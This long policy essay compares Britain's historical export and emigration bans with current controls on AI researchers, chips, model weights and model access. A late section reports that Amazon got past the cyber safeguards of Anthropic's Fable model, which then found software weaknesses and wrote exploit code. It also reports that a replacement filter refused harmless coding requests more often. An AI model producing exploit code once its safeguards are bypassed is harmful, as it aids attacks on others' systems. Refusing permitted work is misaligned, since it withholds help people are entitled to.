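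Fear has already spread beyond the people the rules cover. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites a Beijing resident who said he had felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the internet regulator then assured the public that the measures targeted illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. British workers had similarly misunderstood the emigration acts. Chinese officials could correct a misunderstanding about tourism fairly easily, but reassuring an AI researcher is harder while ministries can keep exit bans secret and the travel approvals remain unpublished.

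The regulation was under three months old in early December 2026, too recent for its effects to appear in migration figures. The British comparison is also imperfect, because many artisans went abroad for wages they could not earn at home, whereas a leading AI researcher in Beijing or Hangzhou can have a well-paid job at a company near the frontier. Such jobs may keep many researchers in China regardless of the law, just as McCulloch thought language and custom would keep most British artisans at home.

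### The argument for holding a few people

A government could reasonably defend a narrow restriction because only a small number of people have managed the largest training runs, and much of what they know is not in any paper. A rival may already have chips, published methods and good graduates, and still waste months on mistakes that one of these people would have recognised. Moses Brown was in that position at Pawtucket before Slater came, and a modern exit ban might have kept Slater in England. Since AI changes so quickly, even a year's delay could be valuable.

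A restriction on people also covers knowledge that other controls miss. Customs officers can look for chips and companies can guard their files, but no search can detect a researcher's judgement about which experiment to run next. If a state restricted only a few hundred named people, paid them well and lifted the restriction after a fixed period, it could slow the spread of this knowledge without closing the border to everyone else.

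The weak point of this argument is that the number of people who know the secrets keeps growing. Researchers move freely among California's AI companies and take their experience with them, so several companies may know next year what only one knows now. Slater's former workers spread his methods through American mills in the same way. A ban on leaving the country does not stop this spread at home, and each move adds to the number of people the government would have to keep from leaving.

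### Liberty and recruitment

Hume's complaint that the British law burdened the poor more than the rich hardly fits China's rules, because leading AI researchers are rarely poor and, in the Manus case, China restricted the movement of both money and people. But the basic objection remains, since the state is confining people for what they know. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave any country. The later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed but not ratified, lets states limit this right by law where national security requires it.

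*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who defend China's rules by comparing them with powers elsewhere. They say the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad would seriously damage national security, and that Australia has a similar power. The comparison is fair for Article 4 as written, which applies to individuals who have broken a rule. It does not justify an unpublished requirement that private employees who have broken no rule ask permission to travel. It is an even weaker justification for applying that requirement to their children, who presumably know nothing about training models.

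The practical objection is that restrictions make a country less attractive to the people it most wants. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous research grants, according to The Straits Times, yet few foreign AI researchers have come. An exit ban on Chinese citizens would not apply directly to them, but foreigners can also face exit bans in China during legal disputes. A Chinese scientist considering a return from Stanford must weigh the September rules as well as the grant. Britain's rivals instead used bounties to attract artisans such as Slater.

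An American exit ban would probably do even more damage, because so many of the country's leading researchers came from abroad. New recruits would have to consider before arriving whether they could later go home. The United States already loses some foreign talent through its visa rules. A Chinese graduate whom it turns away keeps what he knows and will most likely use it at a Chinese company.

Employers can delay the loss of know-how by less drastic means than restricting travel. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using contracts in Britain to keep some departing staff out of competing work for up to a year, on full pay. Such contracts limit what work people can do but leave them free to travel, and the employer bears the cost. The restriction also ends on a known date, by which time some of what they know will be obsolete.

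## What does the record imply for export controls on chips?

American controls on AI chips are stronger where Britain's machinery ban was weakest, because they also cover the equipment that makes the chips. The two policies are otherwise similar. American officials have changed what is restricted several times in four years, the main seller has lobbied over licences, and smugglers sell restricted chips at a mark-up. But a few firms supply the whole world with advanced chips, which was not true of spinning frames by 1843, so the controls can leave China short of compute even if some chips get through.

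### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. They mostly affect Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes these chips, but American law also covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

| Date | What the US government did |
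|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports to China of high-end AI chips, chipmaking equipment and parts for that equipment |
| October 2023 | Extended the limits to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply, and to more countries |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
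| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July and August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Decided to allow the much stronger H200, case by case, with a 25 per cent tariff |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips, added five countries and repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

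Nvidia's best chips remain off limits to China. The November rule covers Chinese companies' use of chips outside the country. Before the rule, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre, provided that neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

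The rule sets the limit at a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it calculates with. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving their Chinese customers. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

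### Tools as well as machines

Britain banned the export of spinning machines but allowed the export of most machine tools. The first US chip rules, issued in October 2022, covered more of the supply chain. According to Brookings, they cut China off from high-end chips, the equipment to make its own chips, and the components to build that equipment. Witnesses who opposed repealing Britain's ban in 1841 had admitted that an effective ban on machinery would also have to cover the means of making it.

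The most important equipment is for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore uses an older type and prints fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and costs more. The research group Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch's research, Somala and Bye (2026) think China is unlikely to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

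The controls had gaps at first. Engineers who took apart the leading 2025 chip from Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese firms had also built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Huawei was still using that stockpile two years later.

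Controlling equipment exports can also encourage other countries to make their own. The Spectator argued in 1841 that foreigners had not learned to make machine tools because Britain let them buy British ones. Export controls now give China a strong reason to learn. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Chinese chip factories have been told to buy half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, so a Chinese toolmaker can count on customers even if its machines are worse than foreign ones.

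### Licences and lobbying

Under Huskisson, a machine could reportedly be approved for export if its screw was thick enough. American chip controls set performance limits, and engineers can design to those just as easily. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia sold versions of its chips in China with slower chip-to-chip connections. A year later the government set new limits that covered these chips, and Nvidia responded with the H20. The government then restricted the H20 but reversed that decision within about three months.

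The H200 decision went much further. It followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers get just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips China's factories would make that year. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

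Gladstone disliked letting ministers decide whom a restriction would bind. The American system also gives officials that discretion, and its 25 per cent tariff on approved chips gives the US government a financial interest in approving more of them. Britain's licences brought the state little or no revenue.

The November rule moved in the opposite direction. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. That suggests the White House had taken control of the matter from the bureau.

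Such reversals are expensive for firms that obey the law. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes contestable claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal, so some data centre owners cannot be sure their past rentals were lawful. Uncertainty also hurt the machine-maker who lost a £100,000 order in 1842 while waiting to hear about a licence.

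### What smugglers deliver, and at what price

In May 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

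The admission deserves more weight than the earlier denial, because Nvidia had an interest in playing down smuggling. It is paid for every chip it sells to a front company, and evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for tighter rules. But the testimony did not establish how many chips had been smuggled, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* treats both the numbers and the methods as open questions.

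Researchers have estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in several ways. The think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI added up the allegations for 2024 and 2025 and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its performance relative to an H100. That was a quarter of the compute that China had imported legally or made itself. Epoch then adjusted the total for false reports and undetected cases, and the resulting range largely overlapped with that of a separate estimate based on the number of black-market vendors and the size of their deals. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a higher estimate of over 450,000 chips in the same two years.

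Customs records provide a check that does not depend on informants. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Somebody in Malaysia was apparently declaring a different product or destination, much as exporters in England once declared machinery as "chaff cutters". SemiAnalysis gives the largest figure, enough restricted chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. All these numbers are uncertain, but they make it hard to believe that smuggling was trivial.

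The usual way around the controls is to order through a company in a third country. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace chips through Southeast Asia and into Chinese universities. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that in most alleged cases a little-known firm ordered far more chips than its business could use. One Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity when all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

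Evidence on the smuggling premium is thinner. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation, which found that smugglers had brought in chips worth $1 billion in the three months after Washington tightened the rules in 2025. The newspaper reported that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost about 50 per cent more in China than in America. That is double the usual premium on cotton machinery in 1841, though less than Soviet agencies probably paid for Western electronics. The figure covers only one product in one summer, and the premium may have changed a good deal since.

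### A higher price or a smaller quantity

Gladstone reckoned that machines made up at most 5 per cent of the value of the goods, so a 50 per cent premium on them added no more than 2.5 per cent to the cost. Hardware makes up far more of the cost of an AI model. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that chips and other hardware accounted for 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing four large models, with staff making up most of the rest. A 50 per cent premium on hardware would add 24 to 34 per cent to the cost of those models. They date from 2020 to 2023, and companies have since spent so heavily on data centres that the hardware share has probably not fallen.

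A rich company or a determined state can still pay a third more for chips. An export control is much more effective if the chips are unavailable at any reasonable price.

Suppose a Chinese company wants 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which cost roughly $40,000 each, or $4 billion in total. If smugglers can deliver any number at a 50 per cent premium, the company pays $2 billion more because of the ban but still gets all the compute it wanted. A French mill owner in the 1840s was in roughly the same position. He paid a 25 per cent premium and got all the spindles he wanted, because Lancashire's many machine-makers would produce more at a higher price, or a works in Belgium would build copies.

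Now suppose that smugglers can get only 30,000 chips that year. Offering them another $2 billion raises the price until some buyers give up, but China as a whole still gets 30,000. The ban then takes away 70 per cent of the compute, however much buyers are willing to spend.

Actual chip smuggling falls between these cases. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, so smugglers have a large supply to draw on. They are limited by how many large orders front companies can place before someone asks where the chips are going, which depends on enforcement. Smugglers seem unable to get any of the most advanced lithography machines. ASML makes a few dozen a year, each about the size of a bus, and its engineers install and maintain them. Bulky machines were also the most expensive to smuggle out of Britain, but Huskisson licensed their export and restricted that of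 small ones.

Judging by the national figures, quantity seems to matter more than price. If smugglers brought 225,000 chips a year into China (half of the two-year estimate that Tavenner cites), they would add about 560,000 H100-equivalents, on the generous assumption that every chip was as powerful as a B300. Huawei should produce about 880,000 in 2026. China would then have 1.44 million in total, about 6 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch expects Nvidia to ship.

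Renting chips has made up some of the difference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total AI compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of the total. If he is right, the November rule could matter more than another crackdown on smugglers, provided the government can find out who is renting which chips.

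### Huawei's chips and Belgium's machines

A buyer in Turin who could not count on getting an English spinning machine ordered one from Belgium. American controls have similarly sent business to Huawei. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, are set to dominate China’s AI server market as Nvidia retreats.

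Belgium was soon selling machinery across Europe and as far away as Mexico. By contrast, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide in September 2026 because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The equipment controls probably explain much of the difference. Belgian factories could buy British lathes and planing machines, while Huawei depends on a manufacturer that cannot buy the best lithography machines.

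Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but that only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on smuggled or stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028 would raise that to about 11 per cent.

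Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, set out Epoch AI's November estimate of the computing capacity at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite pictures to estimate how much power the buildings could use, which came to 286 megawatts, and used Epoch's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. They concluded that about 113,000 chips were running, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the three largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

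China does not seem to be short of data centre buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. China thus has more than 40 per cent of the American capacity to house and power computers, but a far smaller share of the chips that train AI models.

The Belgian comparison also fails when the ban is relaxed. When Britain eased its ban in 1842, Zurich reportedly gave up making cotton machinery. The H200 decision did not have the same effect on Huawei, because Beijing held up the imports to make Chinese companies depend less on American technology. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had reached the mainland. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

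Huawei is therefore protected twice, because the US keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China and China itself limits the second-best. These limits shelter Huawei much as Napoleon's blockade sheltered French spinners. While they last, American sellers cannot win back Chinese customers just by getting an export licence.

### Two readings of the same evidence

Supporters think the controls are holding Chinese AI companies back. The Council on Foreign Relations found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and forecast that they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. It also noted that, under Huawei's published plans, the next chip would be weaker than the current one, which turned out to be correct. By Epoch's measurements, the chip Huawei sold in 2025 was worth about three quarters of an H100, and its 2026 successor is worth about half of one.

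DeepSeek's experience supports the same conclusion. When the company tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. Part of the problem was Huawei's software, which better chipmaking equipment would not have fixed, so the controls do not fully explain the failure.

Critics think the controls speed up China's efforts to do without American technology. Huawei nearly doubled its production of AI chips in 2026, and in September it presented a faster timetable for its next models. Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips are learning to write software for Huawei's, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its next chips. British mill owners helped their local machine-makers in a similar way. Under Epoch's most optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could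 make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least thirteen times as many as in 2026.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but says that they "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them". The controls may be depriving China of most of the compute it would otherwise have in the 2020s while helping it towards an independent chip industry in the 2030s. On present evidence the first effect is much easier to see, because the shortage shows up in production figures and satellite pictures. Judging the second requires knowing what China would have done without the controls, and it had already set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls began.

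Better data could help to separate the two. Researchers could compare the parts of the chip industry that the United States restricted with the parts it left alone. If Chinese firms gained ground as quickly in older chips, which they could always buy abroad, as in restricted ones, the controls probably had little to do with their progress. Britain provided a small test of this kind in 1842, when it allowed exports of cotton machinery but not flax machinery.

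If Huawei's output falls in 2027, once the foreign memory has run out, that would mean much of its recent growth came from stockpiling and smuggling. It would also help to know whether Chinese companies would choose Nvidia's or Huawei's chips if both governments let them buy either, but neither government does now. A regular record of black-market prices might be the easiest evidence to collect. If the premium on Nvidia's chips fell while smuggling stayed flat, Huawei's chips would probably be replacing them. If it fell because more chips were being smuggled in, the cause would be weak enforcement.

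### Registers and location checks

The register of machines that Hindley proposed in 1843 would suit chips much better than it suited spinning frames. Nvidia designs most of the chips that matter, each has its own identity number, and the first buyer of a large order is a known company. But officials lack a reliable record of what happens after the first sale.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, shows how hard it is to keep that record by hand. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked on them at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had looked in more warehouses and found substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. A year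 after the check, outsiders still could not tell which account was right.

Smugglers can also fool inspectors. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes some who filled a site with non-working replica servers so that it would pass inspection while the real ones went elsewhere. An official counting spinning frames under Hindley's scheme would have been harder to fool, because he could have watched the machines run.

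A location check is meant to solve this by having a trusted computer send the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. If the trusted computer is in Singapore, that rules out all of mainland China. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to use some form of location check, moved forward in Congress in March 2026.

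The method gives officials a warning but no way to get the chips back. An owner can disconnect a chip so that it does not reply, and it may already be in Shenzhen by the time anyone investigates. Still, a warning that 5,000 chips had stopped replying would let the government stop the buyer's next order. A customs officer in 1843 could seldom do that because he did not know who the buyer was. Like Hindley's register, the method would also miss what rivals build for themselves, such as Huawei's chips.

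A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba, whose engineers worked on them from Hangzhou. A check would have correctly placed those servers outside China. To enforce the November rule, officials will also need the data centres' customer records.

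## What does the record imply for protecting model weights and access?

A company that lacks the chips to train a frontier model could still run someone else's if it could get the weights. AI companies have a better chance of guarding their weights than Britain had of guarding its spinning machines, because the owners want to keep them and few people need to copy them. But secrecy protects only the lead that a model has over those anyone can download. In June 2026 the US government went further and tried to stop foreigners from using two American models, but it gave up after eighteen days.

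### What a thief gains and lacks

Moses Brown owned spinning frames of Arkwright's type but could not sell the yarn they made until Slater arrived. By contrast, someone who copies a weight file immediately has a model that works as well as the original. The research organisation RAND (2024) argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights matter most because they combine the results of everything that went into training, including chips, data and methods. RAND cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Running the finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief could have produced more than 11 trillion words before spending as much as the training had cost.

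RAND listed only two things a thief would still need, which were chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together. The thief might work out the architecture from the stolen file. Running a large model across many chips also takes skilled engineers, but any company that trains its own models already employs them. A small group of hackers would need few chips, whereas a company serving hundreds of millions of people would need the kind of data centres that China is short of.

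Someone who stole a model's weights would still not know how to build the next model. They would lack the training data, most of the methods and the experience of the people who used those methods, so they would fall behind again when the owner released something better. By contrast, when a French mill smuggled in one spinning frame, local mechanics could copy it and learn from it for decades. Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, but an engineer cannot take them apart and see how to train a better model.

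Leaked model weights also cannot be recovered once thousands of people have copied them, whereas British customs officers could at least impound a spinning frame. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. The French company Mistral confirmed a similar leak in January 2024.

### How well do companies guard the weights?

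AI companies protect weights at the source, as Hindley wanted Britain to do with machines. Manchester's machine-makers wanted foreign customers, but a company that keeps its weights private sells access to the model and would lose business if a rival had a copy.

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company can notice someone copying them more easily than someone memorising an idea. Most employees can also do their jobs through software that lets them use the model without reading all the weights. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the company cannot just keep it on a disconnected computer.

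The threats come from insiders, outsiders who break into the company's computers, and suppliers of the hardware, software or data centres it relies on. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and in government, and sorted attackers by skill and resources. It then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
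|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

Leading companies do not usually publish the security level they meet, so most of the evidence is informed guesswork. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, estimated that most were finishing level 2 or becoming solid at level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Attack Surface AI's newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. Anthropic's description of its security was consistent with these estimates. When it adopted a stricter standard in May 2025, it said the standard should stop most attackers but did not cover the most sophisticated ones, such as insiders working for a state.

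If these estimates are right, the companies could probably keep their weights from criminals but not from a determined Chinese or Russian intelligence service. No company seems close to level 5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says current best practice falls short of it. Engineers were still working out what level 5 would require in May 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

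Companies have reason to spend less on security than the public might want. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety plans, argued that none was on track to stop states from stealing weights by 2027, noting that strong security is expensive and that every company's safety policy left room to abandon its plans. A company pays the whole cost of slower work and extra guards, but if thieves used its model to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on other people. By contrast, the British mill owners who locked their doors stood to lose most themselves if a secret got out.

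### Training methods are harder to guard

A rival that stole the methods behind a model could use them to train many more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND levels to these methods. It cites research showing that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

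At that rate, two years of improved methods are worth as much as having eight times as many chips. For a Chinese company that can get only a fraction of the chips it wants, stealing methods could make up for much of the shortage. The gain would be smaller than that, because the company would already know the published methods and would have discovered others itself. Even so, a government that restricts chips has good reason to care whether training methods stay secret.

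An AI company's methods are difficult to keep secret because they are often short enough to explain in conversation. The company can store its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. The experts in the RAND study thought that even weak attackers had a good chance of learning secrets from people. An employee might accidentally give one away at a conference.

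Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or letting each person see only what their work requires. At level 3, a company would also classify its information, look for insider threats, divide its networks and check its suppliers. They think an AI company could do this and still work much like an ordinary business. Levels 4 and 5 would require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, possibly with the state's help.

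Such measures could slow the research they protect. AI researchers learn from seeing one another's work, as mill owners near Manchester's machine works did, and a researcher who cannot see a colleague's failed experiment may waste months repeating it. A company might reasonably guard its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

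### Learning from the answers

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing anything from the company's computers. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. John Holker did something similar for France in 1751, when he collected samples of English cloth. The samples showed manufacturers in Rouen what they had to match, but not how English workers made the cloth. A model's answers are more useful than cloth samples because the rival's model can learn directly from them.

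Distillation works best for particular skills. If a company collects enough good solutions to programming problems from another model, its own model can learn to write similar ones. But the company must already have a capable model and the chips to train it further. The answers do not include the original weights, and they show little about how the owner trained the model or which attempts failed. The copy will probably be weaker on subjects the questions did not cover.

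American companies made their most detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said the three companies had concentrated on skills such as coding and using software tools.

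Those numbers suggest that distillation supplemented the Chinese companies' own work. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, the three companies together collected about 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on 14.8 trillion, roughly 900 times as many. A company could not have built a frontier model from those answers alone, but the gain may still have been large, because carefully chosen answers from a better model are far more useful for training, per word, than ordinary web pages.

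The accusers also had an interest. They compete with the companies they accused, and Anthropic used the episode to argue for strict chip controls. Outsiders cannot inspect the accusers' account records. Critics thought it odd for American companies to complain about unauthorised copying when they had trained their own models on other people's writing. The year before, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

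An AI company trying to prevent distillation has much the same problem as a port officer looking for emigrating artisans in 1795. A question from a rival collecting training data can look just like one from an ordinary programmer, and customers can lie about who they are. The company has better records than the officer had, and can look for thousands of accounts that behave alike and close them, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected.

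### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify weaknesses in software. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

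After the government learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. It applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States, unless they were US permanent residents. Anthropic said that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it had to shut off both models for everyone. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

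The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that the weaknesses were minor, and that other public models could find them. It objected that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

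After the affair ended, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that all eight it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot in China, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to make the bypass look minor. But if the results are right, withdrawing Fable did not keep that particular ability from anyone. The government may have been more worried about what else a bypass could unlock, since by Anthropic's account, Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, was better at finding and exploiting weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts.

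The legal basis for the controls on AI models was weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but used it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world, which nobody had done before. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export.

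Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses one answer Commerce might have given to this objection, that access amounts to releasing the technology because a user might distil the model. But American rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work out how it was written. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as an export just because a user might distil it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

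A narrower order would have had its own problems. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous answers and all access to it. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people it needed to fix the safeguards. A control on dangerous answers would have targeted cyberattacks more directly, but it would have worked only if Anthropic's filters could recognise those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

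The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let trusted organisations on a list use Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The same day OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. According to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

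On 30 June Commerce withdrew the order completely, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. It also offered to let officials test important new models and their safeguards before release.

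### How the order compares with Britain's bans

The June order covered far more people than Britain's bans, but only two products. British law let an artisan move anywhere in the Crown's dominions, and in the bans' last years it let most machine tools be exported anywhere. The June order made no exception for allies, and it covered foreigners living in the United States on temporary visas. But it did not affect other companies' models, even those that could reportedly find the same weaknesses.

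It also restricted the equivalent of the cloth that Parliament had wanted foreigners to buy. Britain kept spinning machines at home so that it could sell more cloth abroad. A foreign firm that uses Fable over the internet is more like a customer for cloth than a buyer of machines, because it receives the model's work but not the model itself. The comparison fails where the work itself is dangerous, since a model's work, unlike cloth, could help someone break into a bank or build a better model.

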